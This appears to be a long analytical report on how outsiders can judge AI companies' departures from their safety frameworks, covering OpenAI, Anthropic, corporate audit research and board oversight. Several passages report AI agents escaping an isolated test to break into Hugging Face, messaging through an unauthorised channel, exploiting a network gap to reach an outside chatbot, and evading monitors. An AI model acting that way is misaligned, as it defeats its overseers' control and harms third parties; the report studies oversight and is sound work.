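The index's panel comes closest to penalising all discretion. It wants Anthropic to reverse a change that the company announced and defended in public. The case for this approach is that a power to depart from a commitment weakens the commitment even before anyone uses that power. A government deciding whether to regulate, for example, cannot count on a pause that the company may decide not to make. The drawback is that a company gains little by being open if graders penalise an explained change as heavily as a quiet one.

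SaferAI is more divided. It takes marks off for discretionary wording, but it also argues that outside audits can provide accountability without firm public promises, and it gives credit for audits on some criteria. When it discusses revisions, it gives most weight to whether the company explained them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar approach to security. It predicts that companies will probably abandon their plans for strong protection against theft, as their policies explicitly allow them to do. It says that a company that finds the strongest protection too expensive should, among other things, declare publicly that security is poor because the industry is rushing.

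Disclosure has limits as a test. A company could publish a clause letting its chief executive ignore the whole framework, and a grader who cared only about openness would not object. Disclosing a power is also different from disclosing each use of it, as OpenAI's clause on the SAG shows.

None of these graders penalises only the misuse of discretion, although that rule would be closest to how accountants define override and fairest to an honest executive. A grader working from published documents could rarely apply it, because evidence of an executive's purpose is usually inside the company. The rule would also give the public no warning, since the grade would drop only after harm or a leak. An audit of the kind Alaga and colleagues describe would have a better chance of finding misuse in time.

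### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that this kind of scoring rewards rigid wording over good judgement. If "will" scores higher than "may", a company can raise its score by promising things it does not know how to do, or by promising precise things about unimportant matters. SaferAI reports a related argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. SaferAI also acknowledges the view that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, which was one of the reasons Anthropic's staff gave for version 3.0.

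Some of SaferAI's own results support the developers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers to be at the frontier. SaferAI suggests that a company with less capable models can promise more because it is under less pressure to carry out its promises, though the leaders may also have something to learn from smaller companies. Alaga and colleagues guard against empty promises better than SaferAI, because their feasibility criterion lowers the grade of a company that commits to something it cannot achieve.

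The reply is strongest on technical questions. A framework combining the best provisions of all twelve would have scored only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation. A company that set a firm numerical limit on risk today might well have to change it.

Scientific uncertainty is a much weaker justification for discretion in governance, where the best provisions would have earned 75 percent but the median company scored 20 percent. Companies in other industries have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. Scientific uncertainty does not explain why Google DeepMind stopped naming the councils that review its decisions, though it may explain why the company cannot specify every safeguard in advance. A developer could keep its technical thresholds flexible and still commit firmly to saying who may depart from them, whom that person must tell, and when the public will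 find out.

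## Can an outsider tell a legitimate departure from an override?

Few developers have written down who may depart from a commitment and whom that person must tell, so an outsider who learns of a departure has to judge it from whatever evidence has become public. Accountants distinguish override from legitimate intervention by purpose, which nobody outside the company can observe. An outsider can only look for signs that are more common with one kind of departure than the other.

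### Five marks to look for

| Mark | Points towards a legitimate departure | Points towards an override |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Someone with the power to decide made the decision | Someone skipped a required approval |
| Stated reason | The reason is specific and others can check it | There is no reason, or it fails a check |
| Record | Staff wrote it before or during the decision | It is missing, or staff wrote it after a challenge |
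| Disclosure | Those entitled to know heard promptly from the company | They heard from a leak or by accident |
| Gain | The company accepted a cost | The departure helped the decision-maker meet a deadline or target |

Some marks of a legitimate departure are much easier to fake than others. In an invented example, 80 of 100 departures are honest and 20 are improper. If 90 percent of the honest ones and 70 percent of the improper ones come with a stated reason, then 72 honest and 14 improper departures have one. Finding a stated reason lowers the chance that a departure is improper only from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

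A record made at the time of the decision is harder to fake. If 70 percent of honest departures and 10 percent of improper ones have such a record, finding one lowers the chance of impropriety from 20 percent to about 3 percent (2 of 58). Finding none raises it to about 43 percent (18 of 42), so the departure is still more likely to be honest than not.

Whether an executive had the authority to make a departure is a weaker sign at AI companies than in most accounting departments, because safety frameworks give executives so much authority. Whether the company gained is also a weak sign by itself, since almost any release brings in revenue. Gain becomes a more useful sign when a company accepts a large cost it could have avoided.

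### Two disputes over a joint safety board

Two reported cases of bypass, in which someone avoids a required review, happened before OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major new models before release.

In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that it used the unreleased GPT-4 and that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

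Microsoft's test lacks the mark of authority, because later approval could not prevent harm that had already happened. Since Microsoft ran the test, this does not show that OpenAI's executives overrode a control. Their responsibility depends on what they knew and when.

According to Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and the biographer of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting. Management had not mentioned the missed approval during the meeting, which lasted about six hours. That was poor disclosure, but the executives may have been concealing the lapse or may have thought a small test by a partner was too minor to report. Messages showing when they learned of the test and how seriously they took it would help show which explanation is right.

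The second case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an upgraded model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not confirm this.

If Hagey's account is right, the reason Altman gave Murati failed a check. He could have made it up or misunderstood an earlier conversation with a lawyer. His conclusion that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need review may even have been defensible, since a board that had approved GPT-4 might reasonably not want to review every later version. The board's written terms would show whether GPT-4 Turbo was covered, but not whether Altman believed what he told Murati.

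OpenAI's main public account of this period is its March 2024 summary of a law firm's review of Altman's brief removal as chief executive. The summary attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It did not discuss the exchange about GPT-4 Turbo.

Murati could check Altman's reason by sending one message to a colleague, but an outsider would have had no way to check it and no published rule to compare it with.

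### GPT-5.3-Codex and the reading of a table

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is easier to examine because the disputed rule is public. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026, the month it first deployed a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not applied the misalignment safeguards its framework required at that level. These safeguards protect against a model acting harmfully on its own, rather than against a person misusing it.

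In the relevant entry of the Preparedness Framework, the risk column describes models that could get past OpenAI's monitoring or isolation "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" but does not mention autonomy.

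Fortune reported in February that OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and held that the condition in the risk column also applied to the safeguards. The company said the requirement did not apply because indirect tests had shown that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

This reading is plausible. The table matches safeguards to risks, and only the risk with the autonomy condition in that entry involves a model acting against its developer. A model that loses track of its goal after a few steps is also less able to carry out a cyberattack by itself.

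The Midas Project's reading has more support in the rest of the document. The framework includes a condition in one column and omits it from the other. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a safeguards report on misalignment whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any of the three main areas. OpenAI could answer that this entry also concerns models with long-range autonomy, and that the framework lists it only as a potential response.

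An appendix gives a stronger reason to doubt OpenAI's reading. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims a developer can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are adequate, with autonomy tests as the evidence. A lack of autonomy therefore appears to be a way of meeting the requirement, whereas OpenAI treated it as a reason the requirement did not apply.

The choice of reading affects who checks the evidence. On the stricter reading, staff would describe the autonomy tests and any limitations in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would assess whether the tests were good enough. On OpenAI's reading, someone can settle the question before that report exists. If the SAG did examine the tests closely, the two readings may have led to much the same review in practice.

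OpenAI does well on two of the marks. It had the authority to interpret its own framework, and it gave a reason that outsiders could compare with the text. But the narrower reading also benefited OpenAI by reducing the requirements for a commercial release, which suggests an override. There is no past practice to compare with, since OpenAI had not treated any earlier model as High in cybersecurity.

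The company's later language is consistent with its reading of the rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the framework required internal safeguards for Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". That wording proves little about what the drafters meant in April 2025. Their drafts and emails would be better evidence, especially any written before the rule became an obstacle to a release.

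### Anthropic's amendments under pressure

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it expressly excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

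Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision and published the new text with the changes marked, so outsiders could see what had changed and when. It did not explain the timing in the summary on its website. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly weakening the standard just before having to meet it.

The dates fit his account. If Anthropic could not stop sophisticated insiders by 22 May, it would have failed its own standard on the day the standard came into force, and the amendment removed that problem. The dates also fit the possibility that Anthropic checked its standard carefully before using it for the first time and found that a footnote required more than anyone had intended. Anthropic would have made the same change in the same week in either case, so an outsider can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

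Anthropic's earlier plans suggest that it was concerned about insiders before the amendment. In October 2024, it described a programme against insider threats, an end to permanent high-level access to model weights, and a rule that an employee needed a colleague's approval for temporary access. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, and it could have kept all the measures after the amendment. They might stop a careless or moderately skilled employee but not an expert.

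An internal security assessment from early May would be the most useful evidence. If it listed protection against sophisticated insiders as a requirement that Anthropic had not met, Greenblatt's criticism would be much stronger. The amendment would look more like a correction if the assessment showed that Anthropic had always treated those insiders as outside the standard.

Anthropic's response to its late tests in 2024 raises a similar question. The tests were three days late, and Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months, adding about 90 days. A two-week grace period would have covered the delay and kept the tests more frequent.

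The review that disclosed the late tests also described a less familiar case, in which Anthropic replaced the autonomy tests its policy specified with others it considered better, without first amending the policy. Anthropic said the policy's text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an amendment. The new policy resolved the ambiguity, and Anthropic promised to clarify such points beforehand in future.

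Neither case looks much like an override. Anthropic reported both itself, gave reasons and judged that they had posed minimal risk. It also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance, which a company trying to hide its lapses would have little reason to admit. The main doubt is about the remedy, a longer interval, which also saves the company work.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered either lapse on their own, because only Anthropic knew when its staff had finished the tests. If outsiders judged developers by counting disclosed departures, a developer that missed a deadline by three months and told nobody would appear to have a better record than Anthropic.

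### Astra and the standard OpenAI had not written

Astra raised a different problem. OpenAI's framework left the safeguards for a Critical model for a later version, and the model arrived first.

In July 2026, other OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened security on its research systems.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
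|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
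| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another breach of isolation |

The missing update alone does not show that OpenAI broke its own rule, because the framework says only that OpenAI expects to make one. The instruction to halt development until the company has specified a Critical standard is firmer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the August slowdown as required by the framework. But a slowdown is less than a halt, and OpenAI acknowledged continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

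OpenAI has two possible defences. One is that the framework's halt applies to models at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical until 1 September. For models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development. OpenAI could also argue that the security rules it adopted in August were the missing standard, even though it had not added them to the framework.

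The second defence depends on when OpenAI set its Critical standard. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it announced the Critical rating, saying its new safety and security requirements were by then in place. If staff had written those requirements down as a Critical standard and the SAG had reviewed them before 28 August, OpenAI could say it had met the condition for continuing. The condition would have constrained OpenAI very little if staff assembled the standard afterwards from measures they had already taken.

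Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the company improvised its safeguards when it should have drawn them from existing standards. It credits OpenAI with pausing some work and promising a new framework. But it objects that OpenAI began revising the framework after a serious incident, when the framework was meant to prepare for one.

On 7 August, OpenAI described the framework more loosely, as a guide for recognising new capabilities and then planning what to do about them. On that view, the company used it as intended, because staff strengthened the safeguards after tests gave a warning. But that description is hard to reconcile with the framework's own instruction to halt.

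OpenAI published more evidence about Astra than a company hiding a departure would need to. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

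Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether Astra passed, because OpenAI has not published the refusal rate it considered necessary. A rate of 91.5 percent leaves about one request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. Meeting a 90 percent threshold would mean much more if staff had set it before the test than if they had set it after seeing the score.

OpenAI also disclosed findings that weakened its case. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes avoid the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to try. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the simulated attack test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. The revision is a good sign for openness, but readers who relied on the card in the first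 week had a less complete account.

**Who gained.** OpenAI released its most capable model two days after rating it Critical, so it had a commercial interest in finding the safeguards sufficient. But it also reported considerable delays to its research and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Accepting these delays and this expense makes it unlikely that the company was simply ignoring the danger, but does not show that it did enough or would have accepted a much longer delay.

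The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not identify who made the decisions or what the SAG recommended. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the chief executive followed the group's advice, rejected it or acted without it.

### What OpenAI has published since Astra's release

The September pause gives some evidence about how well the August controls worked. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the incident based on OpenAI's account. On 20 September, an AI agent in training exploited a gap in the system that translates internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the work two and a half hours after that.

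The September delay seems to conflict with a rule OpenAI had published on 18 August. Under that rule, when the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The delay was about five times that long. Staff may have classed the alarm as less serious, in which case the rule did not apply, or they may have failed to follow it. The alert's priority level and the messages between the teams would show which.

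Neither explanation suggests an executive override. The episode does show how a precise public rule helps outsiders. OpenAI had published a time limit and then the actual times, so outsiders could compare its conduct with its promise. OpenAI also kept its most capable models out of training and evaluation for about eleven days while it investigated and added two independent barriers. This pause came after Astra was already on sale, when stopping brought no obvious publicity benefit for the launch.

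OpenAI has since published several documents that cover parts of what a Critical standard might contain. On 28 September, it proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) describes offline training and using OpenAI's strongest models to search for ways out of the training environment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

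According to 日本時事新聞, the November document requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

These rules are more specific than the April 2025 framework, and outsiders can use some of them to check later conduct. But they do not amount to the promised update. A reader has to collect them from separate posts and guess which ones OpenAI considers binding.

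### What outsiders could see and what they could not

| Episode | Visible from outside | Evidence that only insiders hold | Readings that remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | The joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but only after press reports | When OpenAI's executives learned of it | Concealment, or a failure to see that it mattered |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing at the time; a journalist's account later | The legal advice and the board's terms | An invented reason, or a misunderstanding |
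| GPT-5.3-Codex | The rule and OpenAI's reading of it | Drafting history and the SAG's review of the autonomy tests | A convenient reading, or the original intention |
| ASL-3 amendment | The old text, the new text and the date | Security assessments from before the change | A lower bar to avoid failure, or a correction |
| Late tests in 2024 | Anthropic's own admission | The original test schedule and records | A longer interval for quality, or for convenience |
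| Astra | The rating, the pauses, the release and the missing update | The date and content of any Critical standard, and the SAG's advice | Responsible improvisation, or a standard made to fit |

Outsiders could judge a departure most easily when the company had published an exact rule and a date. They could then see an amendment, compare an interpretation with the text or notice that a promised update had not appeared. They had the most difficulty with the two cases of bypass, which left no public trace until someone spoke to a journalist. Once known, however, bypass is the easiest departure to condemn, because whether a required approval came first is a question of fact.

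In most of the six cases, outsiders could judge whether the company had disclosed the departure, but only once they knew about it. The stated reasons were often public too, but checking them usually required a colleague's account or an internal document. The most informative evidence is a record made before anyone had to defend the decision, and outsiders could not obtain one in any of the cases.

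The India test is the clearest failure to follow a required process, but the evidence against OpenAI's executives is incomplete. The GPT-4 Turbo account would be the most serious if Altman knew the reason was false, but no public evidence establishes that he did. In the other four cases, the companies disclosed enough for outsiders to criticise their judgement, but the evidence falls well short of showing an illegitimate purpose. An outsider can fairly say that OpenAI released a Critical model without the promised update, or that Anthropic narrowed a standard days before applying it. To call either decision an override, the outsider would need internal records that neither company has released.

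## Do boards, trusts and safety committees restrain chief executives?

Directors can demand internal records that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's board could ask for the Safety Advisory Group's advice on Astra, compare it with what the company did, and dismiss the chief executive if it disliked what it found. Accounting researchers have studied for decades whether boards restrain executives this way, with mixed results.

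### Six actions for an audit committee

An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditors. The AICPA's guidance on override, which a Californian water agency reprinted for its own directors in IEUA's *Audit Committee Package* (2017), recommends six actions:

1. Stay sceptical. Members should set aside any belief in the managers' honesty, because those who override controls are mostly "good executives gone bad", not habitual cheats.
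2. Learn the business. Members need to know what drives earnings, how managers plan to respond to a bad quarter and what their bonuses depend on. Challenging an unrealistic budget early removes some of the pressure to cheat.
3. Brainstorm about fraud. Members should discuss how managers could falsify the accounts and hide it, at least partly with no managers in the room.
4. Use the code of conduct as a benchmark for managers' behaviour, and read staff surveys for signs that employees think their managers ignore it.
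5. Support a whistleblowing channel that sends every complaint about senior managers straight to the committee.
6. Build a network of sources beyond senior management, including internal auditors, outside auditors, key employees and the directors who set executive pay. If their accounts conflict, someone may have overridden a control.

Almost all of the AICPA's advice concerns what the committee knows. The AICPA assumed that a board has the legal power to stop its managers, but worried that the board would not find out in time to do so. It also wanted the committee to make the final decision on dismissing or transferring senior internal auditors, so that managers could not remove the people who inform the committee.

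The guidance is professional advice with no official authority, and it contains no test of whether committees that follow it catch more overrides.

### Do independent directors reduce fraud?

*An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 American companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had no known fraud. Outside directors, who do not work for the company, held about 65 percent of board seats at the companies without known fraud and about 50 percent at the companies with fraud. Having an audit committee made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud.

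Later researchers asked what kind of audit committee helps. In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004) matched 88 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 88 that did not. Corrections were less common where the committee consisted entirely of independent directors and met at least four times a year. In *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, Klein (2002) looked at large American companies for unusual accounting adjustments, which can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. The adjustments were larger where committees were less independent, especially where independent directors were a minority.

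Who chooses the directors seems to matter as much as whether they count as independent, because directors can meet every legal test of independence and still owe their seats to the chief executive they oversee. In *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (2011), Carcello, Neal and colleagues found that independent and financially expert audit committees were associated with fewer financial restatements only where the chief executive had no formal part in selecting directors.

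COSO's 2010 study of fraud cases compared companies that the SEC had accused of fraud with similar companies, and found no meaningful difference in the size of their boards and audit committees, how often they met or how experienced their members were. One explanation is that new rules had made most boards look alike on paper, so these features no longer distinguished the good ones. Interviews with 42 audit committee members in *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2009) support this explanation, as some members described hard questioning and others described a more ceremonial process.

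None of these studies assigned directors to companies at random. Honest chief executives may be more likely than dishonest ones to welcome independent directors, in which case the directors would get credit for honesty that was already there. On this evidence, independent directors probably help, but the label "independent" alone is a poor guide to whether a director will restrain a chief executive.

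### Enron's board and its code of conduct

Enron, an American energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001, had a board that looked strong. Most directors came from outside the company, and an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school chaired the audit committee.

Enron's code of conduct barred senior staff from profiting personally from a business that traded with the company, unless the top executives found that the arrangement would not harm Enron. In June 1999 the board allowed the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run and profit from a private partnership that would trade with Enron. It approved a second, larger one that October. Managers argued that the partnerships would give Enron a quick buyer for assets it wanted to sell. But Fastow would be negotiating against his own employer, and he could gain more when Enron lost more on a deal.

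The directors knew about this conflict and set up controls to manage it. Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer had to approve each deal, and board committees were to review the deals once a year. According to the *Report of Investigation* written for Enron's board (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the officers did not examine the deals closely enough and the annual reviews were too brief. Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, never signed many of the approval sheets that had a line for his signature. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) reported that the chair of the board's compensation committee asked for figures on senior officers' outside income, did not receive them and let the matter drop.

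The Enron board's approval would have passed several tests an outsider might apply to a departure from a rule. People with authority made the decision, heard a business reason and recorded it in the minutes. Fastow's personal gain was the warning sign. The directors accepted it on condition that others would watch him, and then relied on his colleagues to do so.

### What a real check needs

Five conditions follow from this evidence. The first column of the table lists them, and the last compares them with Enron's board:

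| Condition | Why it matters | Enron's board |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment | Directors are slower to oppose a person who chose them | Mostly outsiders, though some had consulting or other financial ties to Enron |
| Own information | Managers can leave out whatever would alarm the board | Heard about the partnerships mainly from managers, and never saw Fastow's income |
| Own staff | Part-time directors cannot check complicated work alone | Left the checking to company officers |
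| Power to stop | A later review cannot undo the harm | Had the power and approved the partnerships |
| Safety from removal | Directors who expect to lose their seats have a reason to give way | Untested, because the board did not oppose management |

A board that meets all five conditions can still make a bad decision. The conditions let directors resist a chief executive but don't make them willing to do so.

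### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board's greatest power over a chief executive is dismissal, and the best-known use of it at an AI company was at OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors controlled a nonprofit that controlled the business, so investors had no vote. By Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

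The law firm that later reviewed Altman's removal concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him.

Some people conclude from those five days that a board's formal power means little if the staff and the main investor side with the chief executive. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Others conclude that the directors used their power badly. They gave the staff almost no evidence and told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement, so even people who might have agreed with them had little reason to. Both explanations can be true, and both suggest that dismissal is a poor tool for routine safety disputes. A committee that can delay one release for a month asks much less of employees and investors, so it has a better chance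 of prevailing.

The board was also poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors had the power to stop a release but could not count on hearing about it in time.

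### The Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, Altman was one of its members. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI agreed to conditions that strengthened the committee so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not block the restructuring.

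Under the conditions listed in Not For Private Gain, the SSC belongs to the Foundation and oversees the company's safety and security practices. It can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release, and has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions. Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings. When the company's own directors decide a safety or security matter, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation can remove those directors.

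These powers go well beyond the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring and lets the CEO release a model without the board's prior consent. Сизов wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (September 2026) that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its right of approval, or the board resolution that defines its authority. Nor has OpenAI explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter, so it is unclear whether resuming a paused training run would be one.

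Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a safety committee at a frontier developer has any effect. He was under oath, and a purely ceremonial committee would not have delayed a model. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its power. If each delay lasted a week and fell in a quiet month, the company had little reason to resist. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for a major sacrifice.

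The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that a veto over releases does not cover safety decisions made during testing. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it was not required. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. Both decisions came before anyone had proposed releasing the model. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but the committee could not have stopped the attack if it learned of the problems only afterwards.

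**Overlapping boards.** Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Removing a company director by simple majority would take six votes, so at least four would have to come from people who serve on both boards. Most of these people would count as independent in the accounting studies, because Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. But they owe a duty to a charity while also helping to run a business that is preparing to sell shares to the public.

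Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics published in October 2026, describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is a business partner of OpenAI. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. A delay to OpenAI's growth could therefore cost some directors money outside OpenAI, and the duty to ignore shareholders' interests may not cover those outside interests. None of this shows that a director's investments influenced a safety decision.

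OpenAI's business must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone was employed to help the Safety and Security Committee oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so his remark may be weak evidence about oversight. If the committee has no analysts of its own, its part-time members depend on the company's employees to tell them whether the company's safeguards work.

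The published conditions also do not protect the committee's members from being replaced by the rest of the Foundation's board. They do bar the chair from sitting on the company's board, which prevents the company from installing one of its own directors as chair.

### What has changed at OpenAI since September 2026

The membership has improved. Until September, Kolter was the only director who served solely on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback, became the second on 9 September. The restructuring agreements required a second such director by late October, about six weeks later. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, which is true of the number of directors but gives too little credit to the choice of Christiano. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI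 board*, wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also joined the SSC, where he can follow a technical argument without relying on management to explain it. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The committee may also gain better information. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears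 much more restrictive than what Altman promised. How useful the assessors are to the SSC depends on whether their findings reach its members before a decision and without going through management first.

Two other events may have made the committee less well informed. The first is the reported dissolution of the Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks from OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the dissolution as a fact, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team remains. A reorganisation could leave the same people doing the same work, so the effect on the committee is uncertain.

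The second is the dismissal of three safety employees in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way OpenAI dismissed them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press or knowingly working with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed. Balesni had been talking to board members as well as senior executives about limits on models that are hard to monitor. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. But directors without staff of their own need employees who will tell them things that management has not, and a sudden dismissal can discourage employees from doing so even if it was justified.

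By these five conditions, the SSC has substantial power to stop a release, and its membership is somewhat more independent than it was in the summer. Its information still comes mostly through the company, and its members' security in their posts depends on a board that includes Altman. A committee like this can probably win a dispute over a delay of a few weeks, but nobody knows what would happen if it tried to hold back OpenAI's main product for six months.

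### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives outsiders a different kind of power through its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose main power is to choose directors, who oversee the chief executive. Anthropic picked the first trustees in 2023, and trustees have since elected their own successors. The trust's board appointments include Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

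Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's report on the filing, a trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide. They can give away most of their wealth without losing this control. It ends only when the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

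The trust's strongest check on the chief executive is its power to appoint directors. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose most of its directors, who could replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. No comparable outside body chooses the directors of OpenAI's Foundation, who fill vacancies on their own board.

Until April 2026 the trust depended mostly on the information Anthropic chose to send it. The revision that gave the trustees their powers over outside reviews also formalised regular briefings for them on model training, test results, safeguards and the Risk Reports. When the trustees request a review, Anthropic can carry it out in private, so the request need not cause a public dispute.

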